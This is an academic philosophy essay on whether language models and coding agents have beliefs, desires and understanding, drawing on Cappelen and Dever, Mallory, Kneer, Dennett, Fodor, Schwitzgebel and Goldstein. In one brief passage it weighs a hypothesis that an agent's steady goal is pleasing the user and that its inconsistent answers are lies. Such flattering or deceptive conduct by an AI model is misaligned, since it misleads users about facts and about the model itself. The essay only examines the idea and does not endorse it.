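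This is a good test because it shows what speakers will stand by. But Cappelen and Dever made up both sides of each dialogue, and they cite no records of what users say when challenged. The test is also easy to pass because the speakers who stand firm are defending the verbs "told", "found" and "conversed". A driver whose satnav told her to turn left will also insist that it really did tell her, and she need not think it has beliefs about the road. Cappelen and Dever are defending the claim that ChatGPT *understands* questions, but none of their dialogues uses that word. If the friend had asked "Did it really understand your code?", some programmers would have said yes and others would have said "well, it fixed it", but an imagined conversation can't show how many would give each answer.

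Speakers can also adjust how loosely they are talking, as when they say dinner will be ready in *about*, *roughly* or *exactly* an hour. Cappelen and Dever point out that "roughly" doesn't work this way in "Claude roughly answered my question". If the sentence means anything, it means that the reply came near the topic without quite dealing with it, which a person's reply can also do. They add that we know what it is for a time to be close to an hour, or a height to be close to six feet, but there is no such scale for being close to answering.

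These two points count against reading the attributions as loose talk, as in the dinner example, but not against reading them as metaphor. "My refrigerator is roughly angry" sounds just as odd as "Claude roughly answered", and a refrigerator with a faulty ice machine isn't close to being angry by any measure. But Cappelen and Dever themselves use the angry refrigerator as an example of something nobody means literally, so a remark can fail to be loose in this way without being literal.

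Their next test uses shared predicates. We can say that Simon and ChatGPT both answered our question, or that Simon answered it and "so did Claude". The word "answered" has to apply to both, and we have no reason to use it loosely for Simon, who is a person. This seems right, but a tourist can also say that the guide and the map both put the church on the left, even though the map has no opinion about where the church is. One word can cover a person and a thing when it picks out something they have in common, in this case the information they give. "Simon and ChatGPT both answered" may be literally true in the same way, which would tell us little about minds.

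The last test is whether a more precise version exists. A cook who says "an hour" could say "fifty-five minutes" if asked. Cappelen and Dever say that people never produce the precise truth that "Claude answered" supposedly stands in for. That is too strong, because Owen's neutral description of the log, in which the agent produced one command and then another, is such a version. Most users have no such paraphrase ready, which might be because they mean their words literally, or because they have never had to think about what happens between the question and the reply.

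All four tests rest on Cappelen and Dever's own sense of what people would say. That is probably enough for the "roughly answered" test, since any competent speaker can check it. But the retraction test depends on what users believe about chatbots, so someone has to ask them.

### Mallory's make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks that users are usually taking part in a kind of make-believe. The leading theories of what gives words their meaning require a speaker to have intentions, follow social conventions, or stand in the right causal relation to the things she talks about. Mallory argues that on these theories the outputs of the chatbots of his time were literally meaningless, though he allows that those of later systems might not be. Since people still learned things from these outputs, he needs to explain how anyone can learn from meaningless text.

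Mallory's explanation comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who treats fiction as a game with props. If an actor playing Brutus draws a banana, the audience should imagine a dagger, regardless of what the farmer who grew the banana intended. Mallory holds that a string of text from Siri is also a prop. "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is true in the game and false outside it, but the user still finds out when the film starts. People often play such games to learn about the real world. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites us to imagine a boot so that we can find the town. Mallory even extends this account to pocket calculators, which he thinks answer our questions only within the game.

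Mallory's best-known case is ELIZA, a simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to play a psychotherapist called DOCTOR. It repeated the patient's words and asked questions such as "how does that make you feel?" Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum attributed this to delusion. Mallory argues that if she had thought DOCTOR was intelligent, she would also have believed she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, one chiefly interested in her private affairs, and she might have worried about switching it off at night. He finds it more likely that she wanted privacy while she typed about personal matters, as a theatregoer in tears may not want a colleague watching. He admits that, unlike Weizenbaum, he did not witness the episode.

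Mallory generalises from this that people who use chatbots either believe they are dealing with agents, in which case vast numbers of people are deluded, or only make believe that they are. He thinks the second is more plausible. He grants exceptions, such as a person who argues with a bot on Twitter without realising that it is one.

Cappelen and Dever reply that people who pretend generally know they are pretending. A child at a tea party may insist that the leaf is a teacup, but most of us step outside the game when someone asks what is going on, and users who say that Claude answered do not. Games also end, because they take effort, whereas this supposed game seems to last as long as people use chatbots. And players can change the rules. When a stick breaks in a sword fight, the children can decide whether the sword has broken too, but chatbot users do not decide that "Madrid is the capital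 of Spain" will count today as a question about their favourite Hitchcock film.

They also ask how *understanding* becomes part of the pretense. The text on the screen can serve as a prop for answering, but nothing there corresponds to having understood the question. Perhaps users pretend that Claude is a person like themselves, and a person would have understood. But then, when Claude recommends sights in Madrid, users should also pretend that it may have been there, and they never do.

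Mallory could answer the points about effort and freedom. We should expect fixed rules when people play in order to learn something. A traveller who uses the boot to find Crotone can't decide that the town is on the heel, and she can keep using the boot all her life. But this answer makes the theory very broad. If everyone who adds up a restaurant bill on a calculator is playing make-believe, so is almost everyone who uses an instrument with words or numbers on it, and we have learned little about chatbot users in particular.

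When challenged, the traveller will say at once that Italy is not a boot, but Cappelen and Dever think that the chatbot user will not deny that the chatbot really answered. So this dispute also depends on how people respond when challenged.

Mallory's choice between delusion and make-believe also leaves out people like Ruth. She thinks the settings-file agent was in a state that guided its search and changed when the listing came back empty, and she calls that state a belief. She isn't pretending, and she doesn't think she has met a new form of life. She may be wrong, but the considerations about Weizenbaum's secretary don't show that she is. Mallory himself separates whether a network contains representations from whether its text means anything, so he could agree with Ruth about folder A and still deny that the agent ever *told* anyone where the file was.

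### Researchers who speak of a model's confidence

It is harder to believe that researchers are pretending when they ask whether a model "knows what it knows" or describe it as more or less confident in an answer. Grzankowski and colleagues report that two of them, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, argued in 2025 that statements about a language model's degrees of confidence should generally be read literally. Grzankowski and colleagues extend this to mental attributions in general, which they read literally by default unless someone offers a more plausible non-literal account of what the attribution means. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has systematically studied what scientists' attributions mean.

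The default seems reasonable, but it only settles who has the burden of proof and leaves open what the literal claim is. Suppose a researcher writes that a model is 80 per cent confident that the settings file is in folder A. She could mean that the network gives the token "A" a probability of 0.8, that it writes "80 per cent" when she asks how sure it is, or that it answers "A" in eight runs out of ten. These measures can give different results for the same model and question. If she says which one she measured, others can check her claim, and it matters less whether "confident" is a metaphor.

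### Knowing and "knowing"

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested whether people would switch to a weaker claim if given the chance. They recruited 513 participants online in the United States. Each participant read one of twelve versions of a story in which "Jarvis" manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is either a human employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that can make its own decisions. The story states either that Jarvis knows about the pollution or that he doesn't. It ends either with a dry season in which many people fall ill or with heavy rain and no harm done.

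After answering some questions about blame, participants saw four statements together on one screen: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it (in scare quotes), that he had information that he would, and that he was aware that he would. They rated their agreement with each from 1 to 7. If people credit robots with knowledge only as a figure of speech, they should prefer the weaker wordings for the robot and the plain one for the employee. Stuart and Kneer found only small differences between the wordings, and these did not vary detectably with the kind of agent (p = 0.39). They concluded that people were unwilling to switch to weaker wordings for the robot and meant the attribution literally.

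Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, says of this experiment that "most people refused" the metaphorical option, but the design doesn't support that conclusion. Participants rated all four statements and didn't have to choose between them, so the experiment can't show what proportion refused one. A participant could give all four a 6, and many seem to have done something close to that. Among the 181 people who read about the robot, ratings of *knew* and "knew" correlated at 0.97.

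If participants had taken the scare quotes to mean that Jarvis didn't really know, those who had just read that a human Jarvis knew about the pollution should have rated "knew" in scare quotes much lower. But wording made little difference overall, and there was no sign that it made more difference for the human than for the robot. The most likely explanation is that many participants didn't read the quotation marks as a downgrade. They may have thought that the marks simply quoted the story. If so, they didn't notice that they were being offered a non-literal description, and their answers don't show that they rejected one.

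The story is also a problem, because the versions in which Jarvis has the knowledge include the sentence "Jarvis knows this." Someone who is sure that no robot knows anything can still agree that Jarvis knew, just as she can agree that Winnie-the-Pooh wants honey. So participants in an experiment meant to test whether people speak literally may be reporting what is true in a fiction, which is close to what Mallory thinks people do all the time. The results on desire can't show how readily people credit robots with wants, because average agreement that Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the groundwater was below the midpoint for every kind of agent, including the employee.

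Another experiment by Kneer and Stuart, reported in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, avoids part of this difficulty. They gave 347 people a similar story in which Jarvis is always a robot and is always aware of a 20 per cent chance that the fertiliser will pollute the groundwater, but they varied the robot's abilities. The simplest Jarvis had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health. A more capable version also had the concepts of pollution and human health, could hold a conversation and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most capable also learned something analogous to emotions, for instance by associating "distress" with a low battery.

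Participants were much less willing to say that the simplest robot knew it was putting people's health at risk, even though in the story it was aware of the chance of pollution, so they weren't just repeating what they had read. A natural explanation is that they thought a system with no concept of human health couldn't know about a danger to it. That criterion has some content, and one could apply it to a toddler. The analogue of emotion made no significant difference, which suggests that these participants didn't treat feeling as a condition of knowing. Kneer and Stuart attribute the change to the ability to think about other minds, but their experiment can't show this, because the simplest robot also lacked the relevant concepts and most of the language.

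### Whether a robot can lie

In Kneer's own experiment, 333 participants answered yes or no after reading about Ken, a hotel receptionist who is either an experienced employee or an advanced robot. Ken thinks that Mary, the manager, is in her office and doesn't want visitors, and he tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. In half the stories Mary is in her office. In the other half she has gone out on an errand without Ken's knowledge, so what he says happens to be true.

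When the statement was false, 92 per cent said that Ken had lied, whether Ken was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75 per cent said that the human had lied and 64 per cent said that the robot had, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a group of 143.

When the robot's statement was accidentally true, people who called it a liar must have been going by what it *thought*, since nothing it said was false. We use beliefs the same way in judging one another, so a sincere mistake is not a lie and a lie can turn out true by luck. Participants again got the thought from the story, which describes what Ken "thinks" and "knows", but they had to work out for themselves whether he lied or meant to deceive anyone. They treated the two receptionists differently on one point, crediting the human with an intention to deceive significantly more often than the robot when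 the statement was accidentally true.

Other studies found limits to these attributions. Kneer mentions work with Mikalonytė in which people accepted that a painting by an AI system was art, but were unwilling to say that the system wanted to make a painting or believed it was making one. Stuart and Kneer cite an experiment by Banks in which participants attributed mental states equally to robots and humans that behaved alike. Yet when Banks asked outright whether a particular robot had a mind, about 60 per cent said no. People who will say that a robot knows something won't necessarily say that it has a mind, and may not say that it wants anything, so survey questions about "minds" alone will miss these differences.

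### What a survey could settle

The robots in the stories about Jarvis and Ken were imaginary, and these experiments took place before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. Reading that a robot "can make its own decisions" is also different from watching a language model edit your files. For evidence about actual users, Grzankowski and colleagues rely on studies by Scott and colleagues (2023) and Colombatto and Fleming (2024). Colombatto and Fleming studied attributions of consciousness, so their survey is a useful comparison but a poor substitute for questions about belief. A user could think ChatGPT might feel something but doubt that it has any goals, or think that it has many beliefs but feels nothing.

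A better experiment could use the settings-file agent. Participants would read its log, written without mental words so that they couldn't simply repeat "knows". Half would be told that the log recorded a human colleague's work. They would then answer separate questions about whether the agent believed that the file was in A, wanted the test to pass, understood the error message and felt anything when the folder turned out to be empty. For each question, they would have to choose between options such as "it believed this" and "it only behaved as if it believed this". Finally, they would predict where the agent would look if the documentation named folder C. If those who chose "believed" made the same predictions as those who chose "as if", the two groups might disagree only about the word.

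Even a perfect survey would show only what speakers mean and whether they retreat to a weaker claim when given the chance. If nine out of ten respondents chose "believed", Owen would learn that most people don't talk as he does, but he would learn nothing new about the agent.

### Common usage as evidence

Usage is still some evidence, because what "belief" means depends partly on how people use it. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the word "plant". Scientists can correct ordinary speakers about marginal cases, for instance by telling them that kelp is not a plant. But a biologist looking for the natural group the word refers to will do better with green plants as a whole than with a narrower branch that excludes much of what everyone calls plants. Similarly, if people readily apply "belief" and "desire" to language models, a theory on which no language model has either should explain how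 so many speakers went wrong, or give independent reasons to accept the surprising result. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this evidence is defeasible.

This argument shows more about what the concept allows than about what any given system has. It counts against Owen if he says that machines can't have beliefs by definition, since many competent speakers evidently don't use the word that way, but much less so if he says that the settings-file agent lacks something that beliefs require. The strength of evidence from usage also depends on where the usage came from. Developers train chatbots to write "I think" and "I understand", so users who pick up these phrases from a chatbot aren't giving independent testimony about it.

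ELIZA is the obvious objection. People talked to its DOCTOR script as if it cared about them, although it did little more than turn their own sentences into questions, and nobody now thinks that a theory of mind should accommodate it. Grzankowski and colleagues cite it as a case where later knowledge undermines the attribution. This seems right for most of the people it fooled, who had exchanged a few lines with the program and overestimated what it could do. What they said is not a guide to the concept of understanding, just as a hunter who shouts "duck!" at a decoy does not show that the concept of a duck includes decoys.

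The secretary is harder to explain in this way, because she had watched Weizenbaum build the program. If she still attributed understanding to it, then people can do so even when they have every opportunity to know better, and usage looks like weak evidence. If she was only playing, as on Mallory's account, she attributed nothing, and her case doesn't count against usage. But then users of ChatGPT may be playing too, and what they say is no evidence of what they believe. Anyone who appeals to usage has to show how these users differ from the secretary.

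One possible difference is in how people act on the attribution. In Weizenbaum's story, nothing the secretary is reported to have done depended on DOCTOR having understood her. A programmer who decides that the agent believed the file was in A, and so corrects an out-of-date line in the documentation, is relying on the attribution to fix a fault. Mallory could call this make-believe too, as he does with the calculator, but the repair will work only if the agent's choice of folder depended on that line.

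## Criteria for belief and desire in the theories of mind

Suppose the programmer corrects the out-of-date line in the documentation, and from then on the agent goes straight to folder B. Ruth will say the correction changed what the agent believes, and Owen will say it changed only the text the agent received. But a human colleague who read the new documentation would also have received different text, so Owen has to explain what she has that the agent lacks, and Ruth has to explain what they share. Philosophers of mind have been writing such explanations for decades, mostly about people and animals. Their theories are a good source of criteria because few of these philosophers were trying to defend a position on chatbots.

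### Interpretationism

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour makes good sense on the assumption that it has them. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett are the best-known defenders of this view. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Dennett's claim that any system whose behaviour we can predict well by attributing beliefs and desires to it is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

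Davidson imagined someone interpreting a foreign speaker from scratch. What the speaker says depends on both what her words mean and what she believes, so the interpreter must work out both together. Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about her meanings and beliefs.

Beliefs and desires raise the same difficulty, because a single action fits many pairs of them. The agent's first command, to list folder A, makes sense if it believed the file was in A and wanted to edit it, but it makes equal sense if the agent believed the file was in B and wanted to avoid it. The second pair does not fit the rest of the log, since an agent that wanted to avoid the file would not have searched for it and then edited it. An interpreter looks for the pair that makes all the logged actions reasonable.

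Defining belief by way of desire, and desire by way of belief, looks circular. David Lewis found a way round this in 1972. He proposed collecting the commonplaces that everyone accepts about mental states and replacing each mental word with a variable. For the settings-file agent, a very short version might read:

> There are states X and Y such that text that gives a folder as the file's location tends to produce X, an empty listing of that folder tends to remove X, a passing test tends to remove Y, and X and Y together tend to produce a command to open that folder.

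Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. The belief and the desire are whatever states make it true. Lewis's full list of commonplaces would be far longer, but the short version shows that a criterion for belief need not contain the word "belief" or a synonym for it.

According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, interpretationists such as Dennett avoid counting every thermometer as a believer by attributing beliefs to a system only when mental terms explain its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. McCarthy's thermostat fails this condition, but the agent may well meet it. Nobody can predict the agent's first command by working through billions of weights, and knowing that it produces likely text isn't enough to predict which folder it will open. We can predict the folder by assuming that the agent believes the documentation, so on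 this theory it probably did believe that the file was in A. Owen suggests that listing A was a fixed opening move, and if that predicted the agent's behaviour better, it would be a good reason to withdraw the attribution.

DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that the theory still attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. Dennett was happy to say that a chess computer wants to win, and he accepted that this would offend some people's intuitions, so an appeal to intuition alone would not persuade him. Ned Block's objection is harder to dismiss because it describes a system that behaves exactly as a believer would but seems to have no beliefs.

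### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine built to pass Turing's imitation game. If a conversation can last only an hour, two people could type only finitely many different ones. Block's programmers store all those in which one party replies sensibly. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints its next line. It would converse as well as a person, although it only looks up its replies. Block thought that any intelligence in those replies was the programmers' own.

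We can imagine a similar table for the failing test. It gives the next command for every possible log so far. If the documentation names folder A, the table gives a command to list A, and if it names C, a command to list C. It also gives the right answer when the programmer asks where the file is. This table would pass the test that Ruth and Owen agreed on, and an interpreter who saw only its commands would attribute the same beliefs to it as to the agent.

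Nobody could build Block's lookup table. If just ten sensible things could happen at each of a hundred steps, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model with seventy billion weights is also far too small to store such a table, so it can't handle an unfamiliar project just by retrieving the log of an identical run. Varied and sensible behaviour is therefore good evidence that a system isn't a lookup table. But Block was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a machine that is merely possible is enough for that purpose.

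An interpretationist could consistently accept that Block's table has beliefs, but this leaves out something we expect of a belief. In the table, the entry that answers "A" to a question is not connected to the entry that writes A into a script, so someone could delete one without changing the other. When the human colleague learns that the file has moved, her answer and her script change together, and we naturally think that one state underlies both. Some interpretationists therefore add a background condition, so that being interpretable is enough for belief only in a system that meets it. If the condition is that one state must serve many purposes, the table fails it, but we can no longer tell who believes what from behaviour alone.

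### Dispositionalism and partial belief

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and infer in the ways typical of believing it. Someone can have a disposition without ever showing it, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody drops it. Ruth Barcan Marcus held that a person believes something if, given their desires and circumstances, they are disposed to act as if it were so. Like interpretationism, dispositionalism does not require a system to have any particular internal structure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that on both theories, even some simple systems that produce no language could have beliefs.

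Eric Schwitzgebel's version includes more, counting dispositions to behave, to think and to have conscious experiences. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will go there when she wants one and say "yes" if a guest asks whether there is any. She will also infer that she needn't stop at the shop, and she may feel surprised if the shelf is empty. On Schwitzgebel's view, it doesn't matter what mechanism produces these dispositions, so an octopus or an alien could also believe there is beer in the fridge.

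A system can have some of these dispositions without the rest, and Schwitzgebel treats such a system as a borderline case. Suppose an agent answers "folder A" whenever the programmer asks where a file is, but always writes the path to folder B into its scripts. On Schwitzgebel's theory, once we know what the agent would say, write and infer, there is no further fact about whether it really believes the file is in A. A yes or no tells us very little compared with a description of which dispositions the agent has.

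The settings-file agent isn't so divided. It looked for the file in folder A, and we can test whether it would also have written A into a script. We can test its inferences by asking it whether a program that reads the file from folder B will run. Nobody has shown that it is disposed to feel anything. If it passes these tests and we count only behaviour and inference, it believed that the file was in A. On Schwitzgebel's full list, it is a borderline believer unless it is conscious.

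Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that conscious experience belongs on Schwitzgebel's list of dispositions. As far as they know, he has offered no argument that including it explains more than a list of behaviour and inferences would. They also think we could know that visiting aliens from an advanced species had beliefs before we knew whether they were conscious. That seems right, but Schwitzgebel could agree about everything we would observe and still say that our concept of belief developed among people in whom all three kinds of disposition usually occur together, and that it is unclear whether the concept applies when only some of them are present.

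A more general objection is that people can act as if something were true without believing it. A spy may work in a foreign ministry for twenty years without ever contradicting the official history. Dispositionalists reply that she has other dispositions too, including what she would tell her own government and what she would do if the regime fell. The reply is good, but it means that the dispositions that matter may be ones nobody can test. This is a practical difficulty with AI agents, because an agent that believes something and an agent that only acts as if it did may produce the same log in every test anyone thinks to run.

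### Wanting and being disposed

Robert Stalnaker defines desire, like belief, in terms of action. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On this definition, the settings-file agent wanted the test to pass, because after one attempt failed it found another way to get the same result.

Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off seems to be a counterexample to Stalnaker's definition. The man is disposed to bring it about that radios are on, so by the definition he wants them on. Chris Heathwood uses compulsions like this to distinguish being disposed to pursue something from being "genuinely attracted" to it, and he thinks only genuine attraction affects how well a person's life goes.

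Here "genuinely" marks a contrast that we can describe, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest one way to apply it to AI agents. An agent is genuinely attracted to an action when it arrives at the action by reasoning towards its basic goals, rather than from habit or something like an addiction. We could test the settings-file agent for this. If it reruns the whole test suite even after correcting a spelling mistake in a comment, rerunning tests is probably a habit. If it reruns only the tests that an edit could affect, the goal of getting them to pass better explains its behaviour. Owen may object that attraction is a feeling, and that this suggestion is about something else. He would then have to defend the view that wanting something involves feeling.

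Some philosophers hold a hedonic theory of desire, on which to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so. On this theory, an agent that feels nothing didn't want the test to pass. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we would still say someone wanted to do the right thing if she acted purely out of duty and took no pleasure in it. Most theories of desire likewise tie desire to motivation, not to consciousness.

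### Representationalism

Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs and desires must be internal states of the believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote his three conditions from 1987. The system must have states that can be true or false, or, for desires, fulfilled or not. These states must have causal powers. And the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. One such generalisation is that people who want something, and believe that a certain act will get it, tend to do that act.

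Fodor mainly argued that everyday psychology predicts people's behaviour very well, and that the best explanation is that the states it mentions exist. A similar argument applies to the agent. If "it believed the file was in A" correctly predicts a command, an answer and a line in a script, perhaps one internal state produced all three. But the agent was trained on human text, which includes a great deal about looking for files, and it might also produce a sensible log by imitating each part of this separately. Ruth would have to look inside the network to find out which explanation is right, so on Fodor's theory the log doesn't settle whether the agent had the belief.

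Dennett objected to Fodor's theory with an example from chess. The designer of one chess program said that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. This was true and helpful to an opponent, but no such rule was written anywhere in the rival program. The tendency resulted from everything else the program did. If useful attributions can be true without a matching internal state, Fodor's theory is too strict.

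Fodor answered by restricting the theory to states that occur as separate steps in the system's thinking. On his view, the chess program tends to bring its queen out early but has no belief about doing so. The settings-file agent makes this more plausible. It may check settings before code in nearly every project. Ruth could say that it thinks settings are usually to blame, and this would help anyone who had to work with it. But the agent might not have an internal state that represents settings as usually to blame. A representationalist could deny that it has one and still accept that it has the belief about folder A.

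| Theory | "It believed the file was in A" | "It wanted the test to pass" | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | Yes, if this predicts more than a fixed routine would | Yes, if one goal makes sense of its choices when the obstacles vary | Block's lookup table would pass |
| Dispositionalism | Yes, if its answers, scripts and inferences agree; on Schwitzgebel's version, borderline unless it is conscious | Yes on Stalnaker's definition; no on the hedonic theory if it feels nothing | One can act as if something were so without believing it |
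| Representationalism | The log doesn't settle it | The log doesn't settle it | Some useful attributions match no internal state |

### Agents that keep their beliefs in a file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that some agents meet Fodor's conditions in a form that anyone can read. In 2023, Park and colleagues built Smallville, a simulated village of characters that ran on GPT-3.5. Each character's memory was a file of English sentences, to which its program added new observations. The model scored these for importance, picked out those relevant to the moment, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for each day. One character began with the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party. It invited everyone in the village, asked them what they would like to do at the party and worked their answers into its plans.

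Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the best candidate for a belief in such an agent is a sentence in its memory file, and the best candidate for a desire is a sentence that begins "You desire that". These sentences can be true or false, they affect what the agent does, and we can predict the results using everyday psychology. The agent even has a language of thought, as Fodor believed people do, and that language is English.

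McDermott's renaming test has an unusual result in Smallville, because the language model takes the words as input. If we changed "You desire that everyone comes to the party" to "You G1073 that everyone comes to the party", the character might well stay at home. The word has an effect because the model responds to it much as an English speaker would, so whether the character has desires is a question about the model rather than the file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have therefore not necessarily fallen for a wishful mnemonic, even though the programmers chose the word "desire" themselves.

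The settings-file agent shows why the sentence alone can't be the belief. The line that places the file in A was in the agent's text both before and after it listed the folder, but the agent's use of the line changed. If having the sentence were enough, the agent would still have believed that the file was in A while it searched elsewhere. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could agree, because they also mention how the program processes its sentences. In the settings-file agent, though, that processing is in the weights, and hardly any of it was written by hand.

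### Representation without settled goals

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether the models themselves meet the conditions, and give different answers for representation and for action. They collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on internal representation. An internal state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in sensible patterns of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and have arisen through a selection process. They find strong evidence that language models satisfy all five.

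Much of that evidence comes from tests on a model's activations, but some is behavioural. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had processed only text, examples that matched names of reds to the numbers computers use for colours. It could then match names of blues to their numbers. This makes sense if GPT-3 had a map of how colours relate and needed only a few examples to line it up with the numbers. Training supplies the selection because it keeps the weights that improve prediction, and keeping track of the world can help a model predict text about it.

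Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a system also needs stable dispositions to act in order to have beliefs and desires, and they call the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive. Some of it comes from a study by Mei and colleagues (2024), in which chatbots played several games. In one, the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses the offer, neither gets anything. After playing the responder, the older of two ChatGPT versions made higher offers as the proposer, while the newer version's offers stayed the same. Coding agents provide richer evidence, because they break a task into parts, write and test code across many files, and change their plans when something fails.

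Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for doubting that these agents have desires of their own. The user's instructions set the agent's goal, each session starts afresh, and the agent's tendencies come from several layers of training and prompting that may not add up to one coherent set of goals. The first reason seems weak, because a programmer who wants a test to pass only because her manager asked her to fix it still wants it to pass. The second can be answered in the same way as Owen's complaint that the agent forgets everything by the next session, since a desire, like a belief, doesn't have to last. The third is more serious, because a mix of tendencies might produce orderly behaviour in one project and quite different behaviour in the next.

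They think instability may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires. If a small change in the wording of a request produces very different behaviour, it is hard to see that behaviour as different means to one end. One of their two replies is that each session may produce a different agent, with its own beliefs and desires. This fits the earlier conclusion that "it" in the settings-file log refers to the entity in that conversation, but doesn't help if the agent changes its goals halfway through a run.

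The other reply is that the agent has one stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its inconsistent answers are lies. This could be true, but almost any answer can be explained afterwards as an attempt to please the user. The explanation supports a stable goal only if it predicts in advance which answers will change, for instance that the agent will agree with whatever opinion the user has just expressed.

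Goldstein and Levinstein also consider an argument that models have no beliefs because their weights stay fixed after training. It draws on Grace Helton's view that you believe something only if you ought to give it up given strong evidence against it, and that you ought to do only what you are able to do. On this view, anything that can't change its mind has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model adapts to new information within a conversation, as the settings-file agent did when the listing came back empty. They accept that Helton's argument may still apply to what the weights store. Suppose the weights encode an outdated claim about a software library, and no documentation the agent reads can change that. By Helton's standard, the agent doesn't believe the claim, however often it acts on it. Many people would call this a stubborn belief, which is some reason to doubt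 Helton's first premise.

They expect the question to become easier for representationalists than for interpretationists. Researchers have much less behaviour to go on with a language model than with a person, but they can inspect every number inside the model.

### Belief by degrees

Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, suggests treating language models as *minimal cognitive agents*, which may have belief-like and desire-like states to some degree and perhaps little else, instead of expecting a yes-or-no answer. His reason is that some of our mental concepts, which he calls deep, depend on how a state comes about, while others, which he calls shallow, don't. Mental imagery is a deep concept. People with aphantasia report having no imagery, yet they can do tasks for which most people use it, such as rotating an object in the mind. We say that they do these tasks without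 imagery, not that they have a special kind of it, because the concept includes something about the mechanism. Nausea is probably a deep concept too. Shevlin thinks belief is fairly shallow, since we often attribute beliefs because of what people do over months or years and know nothing about the mechanism.

Some theories set more demanding conditions for belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that beliefs form automatically, grow stronger over time if left alone, and make people feel bad when evidence goes against them. Language models probably don't meet these conditions. Shevlin answers that whether belief requires them depends on what we are trying to explain. The light-sensitive cells in vertebrate and insect eyes have different electrical responses, so an account of vertebrate vision will include the vertebrate kind of cell, but an account of vision in general will leave it out. Similarly,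 a theory of human belief could include the bad feeling, while a theory of belief in general could omit it.

Even human beliefs vary. A person's religious convictions may last all her life and matter to her very much, whereas her belief about where she left her glasses lasts only a few hours. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they often don't work out what else would have to be true, such as where the real relative has gone. Andy Egan describes such delusions as halfway between believing and imagining. Shevlin suggests describing any belief-like state by several measures, such as how well it responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other beliefs in reasoning, and how much emotion it carries.

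By these measures, the agent's state about folder A responds well to evidence, since one empty listing changed it. We don't yet know how freely it combines with other information, and we have no evidence that it carries any emotion. This description is more informative than "it sort of believed it", because each part lets us predict something different. Adding the parts up to say that the agent had 60 per cent of a belief would be a mistake, since agents with very different strengths could get the same total.

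One objection is that a chess computer, and perhaps a thermostat, will also score above zero on these measures. Shevlin replies that a chess computer's states concern only chess, whereas a language model has belief-like states on almost every subject people write about and can combine them. He thinks anything a chess computer's states share with human beliefs would be too general to explain much. He may be right, but if belief comes in degrees, it seems better to give the chess computer a low score than to look for a reason to give it none.

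### Quasi-belief: setting a question aside

Researchers often want to discuss what a model will do without first settling whether it has beliefs, so Chalmers credits his quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He says a system quasi-believes a claim if its behaviour can be interpreted, under a suitable scheme, as the behaviour of something that believes the claim. Interpretationists give the same definition for belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define his new term and leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a belief.

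The new word can still be used to make predictions. If the settings-file agent quasi-believes that the project runs on Windows, it will probably write file paths with backslashes. Ruth and Owen can both use this to find out why a script fails on a colleague's Mac, without either changing their view on whether the agent believes it.

By this definition, people have quasi-beliefs too. We can interpret the human programmer's behavior as that of someone who believes the file is in A, so she quasi-believes it, and she also believes it. A quasi-belief can therefore also be a belief. Similarly, when Chalmers called language models "at least quasi-agents" in the announcement of a lecture in May 2026, the words "at least" left open that they are also agents.

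In conversation, the prefix "quasi-" easily comes to mean more than it was defined to mean. "Whether this is belief doesn't matter here, so call it quasi-belief" leaves open whether models have beliefs. "Models don't have beliefs, they only have quasi-beliefs" denies that they do, which needs an argument that the definition doesn't supply. Someone could begin a paper with the first sentence and end it with the second without having learned anything about whether models have beliefs. One check is to apply the second sentence to the programmer. If "she only has quasi-beliefs" sounds wrong, the word "only" adds a claim that needs its own evidence.

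We can't always set aside the question of whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks we must eventually answer it. An answer seems unnecessary for repairing a script, but it may be necessary if we want to know whether we can harm the agent by frustrating it. On some theories of welfare, a life goes better when its desires are satisfied, and it isn't obvious that satisfying a quasi-desire benefits anyone.

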